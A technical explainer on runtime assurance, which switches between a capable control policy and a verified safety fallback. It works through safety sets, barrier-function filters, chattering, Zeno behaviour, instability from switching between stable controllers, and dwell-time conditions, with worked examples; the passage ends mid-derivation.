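# Switching between a capable policy and a safety fallback: oscillation, boundary-hugging, instability and learned reliance

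## How a fallback takes over from a capable policy

Runtime assurance is a method of running a machine with two controllers. The *capable policy* does the task well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. A policy is a rule that picks a command for each situation, and this one may be a neural network, a complex optimiser or a human pilot. The *fallback* is simpler and does less, but its designers have good grounds to trust it to keep the machine safe. A *safety filter* sits between the controllers and the motors. It checks each command from the capable policy and replaces or corrects any that would lead to danger. An *override* is any moment when the executed command differs from the proposed one. Engineers use runtime assurance in aircraft, spacecraft, cars, drones and walking robots. Combining the controllers can cause failures even when each works well alone.

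*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the capable policy in this case, and the system's one fixed manoeuvre was the fallback.

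### Why the capable policy needs a partner

A safety filter is easier to verify than the capable policy because its proof does not have to cover the task. Commercial aviation requires evidence that no failure is more likely than about one in a billion flight hours, and testing a neural network to that standard is infeasible. Complete mathematical verification of realistic systems with learned parts also remains out of reach, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). Hobbs and colleagues note that a filter's proof stays valid however the capable policy later changes, but that using a filter does not justify having no confidence in that policy at all.

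Spacecraft docking is an example of pairing a capable policy with a safety fallback. In *Autonomous Six-Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Docking Maneuvers via Reinforcement Learning*, Oestreich, Linares and Gondhalekar (2020) trained a docking policy by trial and error in simulation, aiming for manoeuvres that were robust to uncertain conditions and needed little onboard computation. Such a policy may dock well in every trial and still come in too fast from an untested angle. In the docking task of *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), arriving at more than 0.2 metres per second counts as a crash.

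Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, guard against this with a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches its target. The limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.0041 m/s for every metre of distance, which allows about 4.3 m/s at a kilometre, 0.6 m/s at a hundred metres and 0.2 m/s at contact. Their fallback steers the craft into a parking orbit, an ellipse around the target that it can follow indefinitely without burning fuel.

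### The Simplex architecture

The idea of switching to a simple controller predates the current interest in neural networks. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted factories and armed forces to be able to upgrade control software while it ran. They describe a plant that refused a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had halted production. The usual protection, running identical programs on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help, because the vote overrides an upgrade installed on a minority of the computers, and a faulty upgrade installed on a majority makes the system fail.

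Their answer was the Simplex architecture, which lets the controllers differ and judges the new one by its effect on the *plant*, the machine or process under control. An optional safety controller stands by to keep the plant in a safe state. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upright pendulum while audience members rewrote the control program and added any bugs they liked. The developers report that the control could get better but not worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

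Sha later named the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" in a 2001 paper, whose approach Crenshaw (2008) describes as switching between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) gives the example of a slow sorting program that is verified and a fast one that is not. The fast program may rearrange the list but may not add, delete or alter items. The system then checks that the result is in order, which takes little time. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its deadline, the slow program sorts the list.

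Control is harder than sorting because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha argues that it is enough to know whether the simple controller could still manage the state that follows. Commands that might lead to instability are rejected, and all others are accepted. The Boeing 777 follows this pattern. Its secondary controller derives from the control laws of the older 747, and under its normal controller the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope. Unlike a rejected list in sorting, a rejected command affects what happens next, because the command that replaces it moves the plant and changes what the capable policy sees.

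### Not yet crashed, and still able to stop

The simple controller cannot manage every state in which no rule has yet been broken. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² at most. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the wall is 24 metres away, the car has not hit anything yet, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that currently break no rule the constraint set, and this car is still in it.

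The *safe set* is smaller. It holds the states from which some available control can avoid failure for ever. For the car it is every combination of distance d and speed v with

h(d, v) = d − v²/16 ≥ 0,

so that h is the room left over after an emergency stop. Control theorists call such a set control-invariant: from any state inside it, some admissible command keeps the next state inside too. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, draw the same line with a drone that has not yet collided but is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away.

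A safe set need not be the largest one possible. The set of all parked cars is safe, for example, but useless. A set that is too small makes the filter interfere when there is no danger, but the largest set is hard to compute because, according to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous variables. Designers therefore mostly settle for a smaller set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Simplex, which can use the capable policy only within the fallback's certified region. Docking is an exception. Dunlap and colleagues chose their constants so that the thrusters can always keep the craft within the speed limit. Obeying the limit now therefore guarantees that the craft can obey it later.

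### One control step

A digital controller works in short steps, perhaps ten or a hundred a second. If the car is 27.2 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 m/s, and each step lasts a tenth of a second, one step goes as follows.

1. The capable policy reads the state and proposes a command: accelerate at 3 m/s².
2. The monitor predicts the next state under that command. The car would be 25.19 metres from the wall at 20.3 m/s, and would need 25.76 metres to stop.
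3. The filter decides. The predicted state lies outside the safe set, so the proposal cannot stand, and the filter substitutes the fallback's command or a corrected one.
4. The plant moves, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle starts again.

The guarantee follows by induction. The car starts inside the safe set. A proposal from the capable policy goes through only if the predicted next state is also inside the set. Otherwise the fallback acts, and the set is defined so that the fallback keeps the car inside it. This argument holds however good or bad the capable policy is, but it depends heavily on the accuracy of the prediction.

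The safe set of most machines can't be written as a single formula. The filter can instead test a proposal by simulation: it predicts the next state, runs the fallback forward from there on a model, and accepts the proposal if the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standstill or a parking orbit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with counterexamples that a popular alternative can fail. That alternative simulates the capable policy and hands over when its predicted path turns dangerous, but by then inertia and delay may have left the fallback unable to keep the machine safe.

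### Replacing a command or correcting it

Simplex is a *hard switch*. In the example, it discards the proposed 3 m/s² and applies the fallback's full braking, so the command jumps from +3 to −8 m/s². A filter that corrects as little as possible would instead apply the permitted command closest to the proposal, here an acceleration of about 0.78 m/s², which uses up exactly the spare room. Both commands are safe for this step, but they would feel different to a passenger.

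Two families of filter make such minimal corrections. One uses a *control barrier function* (CBF), a function like h above, and limits how fast it can decrease. The limit tightens as the system nears the edge, so the correction starts early and grows gradually. The other, the predictive filter, searches at every step for a whole plan that ends in a known safe set and whose first command is as close as possible to the proposed one. Researchers who train learning agents often call any kind of filter a *shield*.

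Dunlap and colleagues tested four filter designs on the docking problem. Each filter received commands from an aggressive controller that ignored every limit. "Explicit" filters use a formula for the safe set, while "implicit" filters simulate the fallback, in this study for five seconds ahead.

| Filter | Intervention | Relative computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Substitutes the command that holds the craft on the limit | 1.00 | Follows the limit |
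| Explicit optimisation | Smallest permitted correction | 3.25 | Eases off early and never touches the limit |
| Implicit switching | Hands over to the parking-orbit controller | 11.31 | Chatters |
| Implicit optimisation | Smallest permitted correction | 13.33 | Looks the same as explicit optimisation |

The times are averages over 100 simulations, but the last column comes from a single run of each filter. The two switching filters also had different fallbacks. The explicit filter's fallback was designed to hold the limit exactly, which may be why it ran smoothly, so the table does not show that simulation causes chattering. Researchers also disagree about which filters chatter. Hobbs and colleagues attribute chattering to hard switching and say that minimal correction removes it, while Jäger and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of filters that optimise online. The docking runs support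 Hobbs and colleagues, but only weakly, because each filter was run once.

### Handing over and handing back

The *forward switch* is the handover from the capable policy to the fallback, and the safe set determines when it must happen. No comparable theorem determines when to make the *return switch*, the handover back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the test no longer detects danger, from latched designs, which wait for a separate condition. The F-16 system, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to balance a real pendulum. They switched to the fallback when an instability index reached 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1.

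Once control can pass both ways, neither controller alone describes the machine. The usual description is a *switched system*. It has a state x (for the car, distance and speed), an active mode q that names the controller in charge, and a rule for changing the mode. Between changes the state moves by the law of the active mode:

ẋ = f_q(x), with q = capable or fallback,

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes.

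A *hybrid system* writes the rule for changing mode into the model as well. It joins state and mode into one variable z = (x, q) and needs four ingredients. The flow set C contains the situations in which z moves continuously, and the flow map F gives its direction and speed there. The jump set D contains the situations in which z changes at a stroke, and the jump map G gives its new value:

ż = F(z) while z is in C; z⁺ = G(z) when z is in D.

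For the car, C contains the states in which the active controller may continue, and D contains those in which a switch is due. G changes q but leaves distance and speed unchanged. The return rule is now an explicit part of D, so it can be analyzed like the rest of the system.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA take a related approach. They write Simplex as a short program that combines continuous motion with discrete switches, and prove it safe with a computer proof assistant while treating the capable policy as a black box. In their basic version the fallback may keep control for any length of time, and a second version adds a separate condition for returning control to the capable policy. In one example, a drone must not come too close to the drone ahead, and its fallback is to brake. The monitor checks only at intervals,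 and the proof revealed an unstated requirement that the interval be no longer than the time the drone needs to brake from its top speed to its lowest.

The policy itself may also change as it learns. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more *reward* over time, where the reward is a number that scores each action in each state. Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find the switching rule itself, with a reward for time spent under the untrusted controller.

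If the same threshold triggers the switch to the fallback and the switch back, the state may cross it many times a second, and the machine *chatters* between two commands. With longer intervals between switches, the machine can settle into a *limit cycle*, in which the fallback retreats, the capable policy advances again, and the machine never finishes the task. Switching between two controllers at the wrong moments can also cause *instability*, driving the machine further and further from its resting point even if each controller alone would bring it to rest. A filter that corrects commands as little as possible can cancel the part that leads to the goal, leaving the machine *stuck at the edge* of the safe set. A policy trained under constant overrides may come to *rely* on them and fail once they are gone.

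## Rapid switching at a single threshold

Chattering can occur even when both controllers work as designed. Suppose a vehicle drives in a straight line towards a wall at the 10-metre mark. The capable policy moves it forward at 1 m/s towards a goal at 9.5 metres. The fallback reverses at 2 m/s and acts whenever the position is 9 metres or more. A computer checks the position every 0.1 seconds and runs the chosen controller until the next check. Once the vehicle reaches 9 metres, it moves as follows.

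| Time | Position | Active controller | Movement before the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 9.0 m | Fallback | 0.2 m back |
| 0.1 s | 8.8 m | Capable policy | 0.1 m forward |
| 0.2 s | 8.9 m | Capable policy | 0.1 m forward |
| 0.3 s | 9.0 m | Fallback | 0.2 m back |

The cycle lasts 0.3 seconds and contains one switch in each direction, or about 6.7 switches a second. The vehicle never hits the wall, but it also never gets closer to its goal. The capable policy reads only the current position, so it gives the same command every time the vehicle returns to 8.9 metres, and the cycle repeats forever.

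The vehicle can also overshoot the threshold. If it is at 8.95 metres at one check, the capable policy stays in charge, and the vehicle is at 9.05 metres by the next. The overshoot is always less than the distance the capable policy covers in one interval, here 0.1 metres. The metre between the threshold and the wall is more than enough for that, but a faster vehicle would need more room.

### Checking more often

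More frequent checks make the movement smaller and the switching faster. If the interval between checks is T seconds, the cycle lasts 3T, and the vehicle switches 2/(3T) times a second. At a hundred checks a second, it switches about 67 times a second within a band of 2 centimetres, and at a thousand, about 667 times a second within 2 millimetres. As T shrinks to zero, the vehicle comes to rest at 9 metres while the command alternates infinitely fast. Control theorists call motion that stays on a switching threshold a *sliding mode*.

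An ordinary differential equation cannot describe this state. Cortés (2009) proves this for an almost identical example in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems*, and the same argument applies to the vehicle. At exactly 9 metres, the rule sets the velocity to −2 m/s. An instant later the vehicle is below 9 metres, where the rule sets the velocity to +1 m/s. A solution in the usual sense needs a velocity that changes continuously, and this one jumps. Standing still is not a solution either, because neither controller commands zero velocity.

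The mathematician A. F. Filippov proposed a wider definition of a solution. At the threshold it replaces the single velocity with every weighted average of the velocities on the two sides, which for the vehicle means everything from −2 to +1 m/s. Zero lies in that range, so resting at 9 metres now counts as a solution. If the capable policy is active for a share a of the time, then

1·a − 2(1 − a) = 0, which gives a = 2/3.

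The capable policy has the same share in the sampled vehicle, where it runs for two of every three intervals. The average describes only the net motion, and the motors still receive +1 and −2 in turn.

Filippov's definition also matches observed physics. Cortés gives the example of a brick sliding down a ramp with enough friction to stop it. Friction opposes the motion, so the force changes abruptly when the velocity passes through zero, and the usual equation has no solution in which the brick stays put. Filippov's version has a solution in which the brick stays put, as real bricks do.

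### When the controllers oppose each other

The vehicle chatters because, on each side of the threshold, the active controller pushes towards it. To state this for any machine, let s(x) be a function of the state that is negative where the capable policy acts and zero or positive where the fallback acts. For the vehicle, s is the position minus 9. Write ∇s for the direction in which s rises fastest, and f for the velocity of the state under each controller. A sliding mode occurs where

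∇s · f_capable > 0 and ∇s · f_fallback < 0.

If both controllers push the state across the threshold in the same direction, it crosses once. If both push the state away from the threshold, a state that starts exactly on it can leave on either side, and the equations do not determine which.

When the two inequalities hold, a formula in *On the Relaxation of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (2017) gives the fallback's share of the time:

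(∇s · f_capable) / (∇s · f_capable − ∇s · f_fallback).

For the vehicle this is 1/(1 + 2), or one third.

Runtime assurance tends to satisfy both inequalities. Designers build the fallback to move the system away from danger, and the capable policy moves it towards the threshold whenever the route to the goal crosses that threshold. A filter with a single threshold is therefore likely to chatter on any task that leads close to the limit.

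A machine that can move in more than one direction may still make some progress. Suppose the capable policy also moves the vehicle along the wall at 1 m/s, while the fallback only reverses. At the threshold, the motion towards the wall averages out to zero, and the vehicle slides along the wall at an average of 2/3 m/s. Cortés describes a robot that always moves away from the nearest wall of a square room. Near a corner, it slides along the diagonal, where the nearest wall changes from one to the other.

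### Infinitely many switches in finite time

*Zeno behaviour* means that a model makes infinitely many switches or jumps in a finite time. The name comes from Zeno of Elea, whose paradoxes include the race between Achilles and the tortoise. The standard example is a bouncing ball. In Johansson's *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, the ball leaves the ground at 10 m/s, gravity is 10 m/s², and each bounce halves the speed. The flights last 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 seconds and so on, so the model makes infinitely many bounces in 4 seconds.

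Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, describe two leaking tanks that share one hose. The safety rule is that neither tank may fall below its minimum level, so a controller moves the hose to whichever tank has fallen to its minimum. In Johansson's numbers, the tanks lose 2 and 3 units of water a second, the hose supplies 4, and each tank starts with 2 units and has a minimum of 1. The first switches come after about 0.33, 1.17, 1.44, 1.72 and 1.81 seconds, and they crowd together as the time approaches 2 seconds.

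The tanks lose more water than they receive, so one of them must eventually fall below its minimum. The model never reaches that point, because its infinitely many switches all happen in the first 2 seconds, while both tanks are still above their minimums. Someone could therefore prove that the model never breaks the safety rule, even though the real tanks would run dry. Anyone who verifies a switching controller has to rule out Zeno behaviour before relying on a safety proof.

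*Beyond Zeno* (Zheng, Lee and Ames, 2006) treats Zeno behaviour as a sign that the model is incomplete. The bouncing-ball model has no state for a ball lying on the ground, and the tank model has none for both tanks being at the minimum. One possible way to complete the tank model is to give each tank half the inflow. With Johansson's numbers, the first tank would then hold its level and the second would lose one unit a second. The missing state also matters in practice, because a computer needs time to process each switch, so a simulation effectively halts near the critical moment.

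The vehicle becomes Zeno if the model checks its position continuously. Unlike the ball, whose bounces come closer together, the vehicle makes all its switches at the instant it reaches 9 metres. *Decentralized Goal Assignment and Safe Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks* (2014) calls this pattern "chattering Zeno" and traces it to controllers that oppose each other at a switching surface. Robots that switch between behaviours can have the same problem. In *Behavior Based Robotics Using Regularized Hybrid Automata*, Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry (1999) removed it from a model of a mobile robot by adding modes, and tested the robot's performance experimentally. Using separate thresholds for the two directions also prevents it. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) points out that no continuous path can cross the gap between them infinitely often in a finite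 time.

### Sampling, delay and noise

No real machine is Zeno, because hardware limits how often it can switch. The vehicle in the table checks ten times a second, so it can switch at most ten times a second and chatters without being Zeno. A Zeno model of a controller is still a useful warning that the real machine will probably switch about as fast as its hardware allows. The switching rate and the size of the swings depend on sampling, delay and measurement noise.

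Delay alone can cause oscillation. Suppose the computer monitors the vehicle continuously, but each switch takes effect 0.1 seconds late. The vehicle passes 9 metres and reaches 9.1 before the fallback starts. It then reverses past 9 metres and reaches 8.8 before the capable policy returns. The vehicle swings across 0.3 metres, and each full cycle takes 0.45 seconds, which gives about 4.4 switches a second. The capable policy is still active for two thirds of the time, because that share depends only on the two speeds.

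Measurement noise can cause switching even if the capable policy is not pushing towards the threshold. If the capable policy has parked the vehicle at 8.98 metres and the sensor is wrong by up to 3 centimetres, some readings will exceed the 9-metre threshold. Each of these readings makes the fallback reverse the vehicle by 20 centimetres, although nothing dangerous has happened. The capable policy then drives back to where it was parked, and the next bad reading triggers the fallback again.

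Averaging recent readings would suppress the noise, but it makes the information older. If the average lags the true position by 0.2 seconds, a vehicle moving at 1 m/s is 20 centimetres past where the filter places it. *The Space-Time Transform* (Malik, 2026) proves that a safety filter fed with smoothed readings can let the machine cross the true boundary while the smoothed value still looks safe. Malik builds the smoothing into the safety condition itself, with an allowance for the lag. In simulations, this cut the total variation of the command (the sum of all its ups and downs) by over 99% compared with conventional barrier methods, and every run stayed safe. The simulations covered only one type of system, so the reduction may differ in others.

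### Chattering without an explicit threshold

*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a filter based on a control barrier function can chatter when it runs on a digital computer, even though it has no switch.

At each step the filter looks for the command u that is closest to the proposal and satisfies

ḣ ≥ −γ(h),

where h is the barrier function, ḣ is its rate of change, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, therefore, h may not fall at all. The command affects ḣ by an amount that varies with the state, and in some states it has no effect.

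A drone that moves only up and down shows how this happens. Let p be its height relative to the middle of its permitted range, v its upward velocity and u its upward acceleration. A barrier function from the group's later simulations, in convenient units, is

h = 1 − p² − 2v², so that ḣ = −2pv − 4vu.

The command enters the filter's condition only through the term −4vu, which is zero when v = 0. The condition then becomes 0 ≥ −γ(h), which every command satisfies, so the filter passes any proposal unchanged. At the bottom of the range, where p = −1 and v = 0, it even passes a command to accelerate downwards.

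A continuous filter would step in as soon as the drone began to sink, but a digital filter holds the downward command until the next step. By then the drone is sinking, and at the edge of the safe set the filter's condition requires an upward acceleration of at least 0.5. That command soon makes the drone rise slightly, and the filter accepts the downward proposal again. The executed command therefore pushes the velocity back towards zero on both sides of a hidden threshold at v = 0. This is the condition that keeps the vehicle at 9 metres.

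Inside the safe set, the correction still changes continuously with speed, but more and more steeply near the edge. With γ(h) = 2h and a proposal of −1, the filter near the bottom of the range leaves the proposal alone at sinking speeds up to about h/3 and starts to correct strongly just beyond that. When h is small, the drone can cross this narrow range of speeds within a single step.

*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) builds on an earlier theorem to show that the problem affects every system in a broad class. If the command always acts in the same direction and a single smooth function h describes a bounded safe set, the set's edge must contain at least one point where the command has no immediate influence on h. Geometrically, a smooth closed curve has a tangent parallel to every direction. The docking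 filters of Dunlap and colleagues probably avoided the problem because their barrier was a speed limit, and thrust changes speed directly. That would explain why their runs were smooth while Brunke's group observed chattering.

### Three remedies and a test flight

Brunke and colleagues propose three changes to the filter.

1. They add a penalty that pulls the command towards a known safe backup. The penalty grows as the command's influence on h shrinks, and when the influence is almost zero the filter simply applies the backup.
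2. They rotate or shift the safe set, so that the states with no influence lie where the capable policy is harmless.
3. They replace the smooth safe set with a smaller one that has several flat sides, and choose the sides so that the command influences the distance to each of them everywhere.

In simulation, the capable policy proposed a constant command of −0.1. The standard filter ran a thousand times a second, yet its output swung between −3.20 and 2.04, and the system left the safe set. All three remedies prevented the chattering and kept the system in the safe set.

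The group then flew a Crazyflie, a 33-gram quadrotor, with a filter meant to keep it off the floor. The capable policy set the thrust 5% below what the drone needed to hover, so the drone sank. The table gives the results.

| Filter | Chattering | Stayed in the original safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Strong, from 14% of the drone's weight below hover thrust to 37% above | No |
| Penalty | Slight, from 0.16% below to 2% above | Yes |
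| Rotated safe set | None | Yes |
| Safe set with five flat sides | None | Yes, but it briefly left the new, smaller set |

These flights are demonstrations on one small drone, and each remedy has a drawback. The flat-sided set excludes a large part of the original safe region. To rotate the set usefully, designers need to know in advance where the command loses its influence, which can be infeasible to compute for complex systems. The penalty avoids that calculation, but it needs a backup that leads out of the problematic states. Otherwise the chattering stops, but the backup stays in control indefinitely and the machine stands still.

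The later paper by Brunke and colleagues develops the idea of using several barrier functions by replacing the ellipse with two overlapping ones, centred on different velocities. A single ellipse does not constrain the command at v = 0, but both of the new ones do. In simulation, the filter with one barrier chattered and left the safe set even at 10,000 steps a second, so faster hardware would not have solved the problem. The filter with two barriers did neither. A quadrotor test at 60 steps a second showed the same difference.

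The same paper derives how short the interval between steps must be to guarantee safety at all times. At 10,000 steps a second, the guarantee requires only a tiny reduction of the safe set. At 100 steps a second, the required reduction is so large that the filter cannot always find a permitted command. The group therefore ran the slower version without the reduction, and it behaved almost identically. On a machine with an ordinary computer, this remedy has worked well in tests but has not been proven safe.

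Filters that plan ahead can chatter too. In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig describe a controller that approaches a limit, is pushed back by the filter, and approaches again a few steps later. They reduce this chatter by making the filter look further ahead.

### What chattering costs

The simplest problem is wear. In an hour, the vehicle from the first example reverses direction 24,000 times and drives 4.8 kilometres within the same 20 centimetres. Each reversal loads the motor and gears, and a real vehicle would also need time and energy to change speed. Levant (2012) warns that rapid switching may also cause dangerous vibrations. A command that alternates several times a second can shake a flexible arm or wing at its natural frequency, and the simple model inside the safety filter may not include that motion.

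Chattering can undermine a filter's safety guarantee, which depends on a model of the machine and on bounds for the model's errors. Engineers usually fit both to data from ordinary operation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that both may be inaccurate for rapid command changes that the engineers did not account for. The filter's own commands can then make the model less reliable at the edge of the safe set, where the filter depends on it most.

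Chattering can also cause violations between checks. A barrier filter certifies a command for the state at the moment of the check, but the command acts until the next check. The large corrections that come with chattering move the machine further in that time than gentle commands would, and can take it outside the safe set before the filter checks again.

Lost progress is easy to overlook in a log file. The stalled vehicle never touches the wall and spends two thirds of its time under the capable policy, so it would score 67% on the measure that Miller and colleagues reward. Counting the switches or measuring the distance left to the goal would reveal the problem.

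## Instability from switching between two stable controllers

The chattering vehicle stalls but stays within a few centimetres of its threshold. Switching can also make the swings grow without limit, even when both controllers are stable. *Studies in Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1995) gives a small example. Two numbers, x1 and x2, describe how far the machine is from rest, and each controller changes them as follows.

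- Controller 1: ẋ1 = −0.1x1 + x2 and ẋ2 = −10x1 − 0.1x2
- Controller 2: ẋ1 = −0.1x1 + 10x2 and ẋ2 = −x1 − 0.1x2

The coefficients form the matrices A1 = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and A2 = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]].

On a chart with x1 across and x2 upwards, both controllers move the state clockwise around zero along a slowly shrinking ellipse. Each turn takes 1.99 seconds and brings the state 18% closer to zero. The ellipses differ only in shape. Controller 1's is √10 (about 3.2) times as tall as it is wide, and controller 2's is √10 times as wide as it is tall.

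Now let controller 1 act wherever x1·x2 is zero or negative, and controller 2 everywhere else. From (1, 0), the state moves as follows.

1. Controller 1 acts for a quarter turn, which takes 0.50 seconds. The state moves from the narrow side of the tall ellipse to its far end, at (0, −3.01).
2. The product x1·x2 becomes positive, and controller 2 takes over. The state is now on the narrow side of the wide ellipse, and the next quarter turn takes it to (−9.05, 0).
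3. Controller 1 returns, and the pattern repeats.

Each quarter turn multiplies the distance from zero by 3.16, and damping reduces the result by only about 5%, so the distance grows by a factor of 3.01. It grows 82-fold in a full turn and more than a billionfold in ten seconds.

### The same controllers under other rules

The outcome depends on where the switches happen. The table shows how the distance from zero changes over half a turn, or 0.99 seconds.

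| Rule | Distance after half a turn |
|---|---|
| Either controller alone | 0.905 times as large |
| Controller 1 where x1·x2 ≤ 0, controller 2 elsewhere | 9.05 times as large |
| The same rule with the controllers exchanged | 0.09 times as large |
| Controller 1 on one side of a straight line through zero, controller 2 on the other | 0.905 times as large |

If the controllers swap places, each one carries the state from the far end of its ellipse to the narrow side, and the machine settles much faster than under either controller alone. If the switches happen on a straight line through zero, each controller acts for half a turn, which cancels any stretching it caused and leaves only the damping.

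Branicky points out that the state grows under one arrangement of the two controllers and shrinks under the reverse, so some blend of them must produce a closed loop. If each controller's matrix is replaced by a weighted average of 52% its own and 48% the other's, the state circles forever under the original switching rule, without settling or escaping.

Switching much faster can keep the system stable. If a timer alternates between the controllers hundreds of times a second and gives them equal time, the state follows the average of the two motions, a circular spiral that shrinks at the same rate as before. The dangerous rate for this pair is about two switches a second, because the state then makes a quarter turn between switches.

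### One energy function for both controllers

Engineers prove that a machine settles by finding a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that behaves like energy in a system with friction. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every possible motion. Suitable functions for the example are

V1 = 10x1² + x2² and V2 = x1² + 10x2².

Under controller 1, the terms that contain x1·x2 cancel, which leaves V̇1 = −0.2V1. Controller 2 lowers V2 at the same rate. The trouble comes from the effect of each controller on the other's function. Under controller 2,

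V̇1 = −0.2V1 + 198·x1·x2.

Controller 2 therefore raises V1 wherever x1·x2 is more than slightly positive, which is where the destabilising rule uses it. Similarly, controller 1 raises V2 where x1·x2 is negative.

If a single function V, called a common Lyapunov function, falls under both controllers in every state, the system is stable under any switching pattern. A switch changes the controller but not the state, so V does not jump. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain that the converse also holds for linear systems, so a pair that settles under every possible switching pattern has a common Lyapunov function. The pair in the example has none, because at least one pattern makes it unstable.

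A pair of stable controllers has a common function if their matrices *commute*, meaning that A1A2 = A2A1, which is easy to check. The final state then depends only on the total time under each controller, not on the order of the switches. Few real pairs commute, and the two matrices above do not.

For other pairs, engineers usually look for a common function that is quadratic, like V1 and V2, because software can search for those efficiently, but this search can miss stable pairs. Lin and Antsaklis describe a damped spring whose stiffness jumps between 0.06 and 1.94. No quadratic function works for both values, yet the spring comes to rest under any switching, which can be proved with a function assembled from several quadratic pieces. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews results showing that deciding whether a pair is stable under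 any switching is computationally intractable in general and undecidable in some forms.

### A separate function for each controller

Without a common function, each controller can have its own, but switching must then meet certain conditions. Branicky requires that controller 1's function, V1, not rise while controller 1 is active. Each time controller 1 takes over, V1 must also be no higher than it was the previous time controller 1 took over. The same rules apply to every other controller and its function. V1 may rise while controller 2 is active, as long as it has come back down by the time controller 1 returns. An earlier note, Branicky (1993), *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, uses a stricter condition, under which V1 must be lower when controller 1 takes over than it was when controller 1 last stopped.

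These conditions guarantee that a state starting close enough to rest stays close. Proving that it also converges requires the values at successive takeovers to shrink towards zero. Under the destabilising rule, V1 is 10 when controller 1 first takes over and about 820 when it takes over again, half a turn later. When the switches happen on a straight line, V1 falls by a third from one takeover to the next.

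Some aircraft use a logical rule to choose between two conventional controllers. Engineers had checked the stability of such systems only by extensive simulation, but Branicky used the method to prove, for a realistic set of cases, that the aircraft settles from any starting state. The drawback is that the condition depends on the values of V at future switches, so a designer has to know a good deal about the path the machine will take.

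### How long a controller must stay active

A minimum time between switches, called a *dwell time*, removes the need to predict the path. Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, credits Morse with formulating dwell time in 1996. The derivation assumes that each V falls at a rate of at least λ while its controller is active, and that a switch raises the value by at most a factor μ, so that V_new ≤ μ·V_old in every state.

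If a controller stays active for τ seconds, its function shrinks by a factor of e^(−λτ). The switch that follows then multiplies the value by at most μ. Over one interval and one switch,

V_after ≤ μ·e^(−λτ)·V_before.

The value shrinks from switch to switch if μ·e^(−λτ) is less than 1, which means

τ > ln μ / λ.

In the example, λ is 0.2. V1 and V2 can each be at most ten times the other, so μ is 10. V2 reaches this limit when x1 is zero. The bound is ln 10 / 0.2, or about 11.5 seconds. In that time the state makes almost six turns, and the damping cancels the largest stretch the ellipses can cause.

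The bound is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The fast-settling rule in the table switches every half second, and the straight-line rule about once a second. The bound is long because it must cover the worst pattern in which each controller acts for at least τ seconds at a time. For this pair it is almost exact. Switching every 11.42 seconds gives each controller 23 quarter turns at a time, and from a start at (1, 0) the distance grows by about 0.9% per switch. Switching every 0.99 seconds is safe because every interval is exactly half a turn. A test at one fixed interval therefore does not show that longer intervals are safe.

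For many other pairs the bound is too cautious. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) compares it with an exact condition for fixed dwell times. The simple bound allows for the worst jump in any state, whereas the exact condition follows the old controller's motion for τ seconds and then compares the two functions. The exact condition requires a solution of the equations of motion, which engineers often do not have. The bound also depends on the choice of functions, and *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2023) uses linear programming to compute it.

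### Slow switching on average

A fixed dwell time forbids even one early switch. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, relax it by limiting the number of switches in any period of length T to

N ≤ N0 + T/τa.

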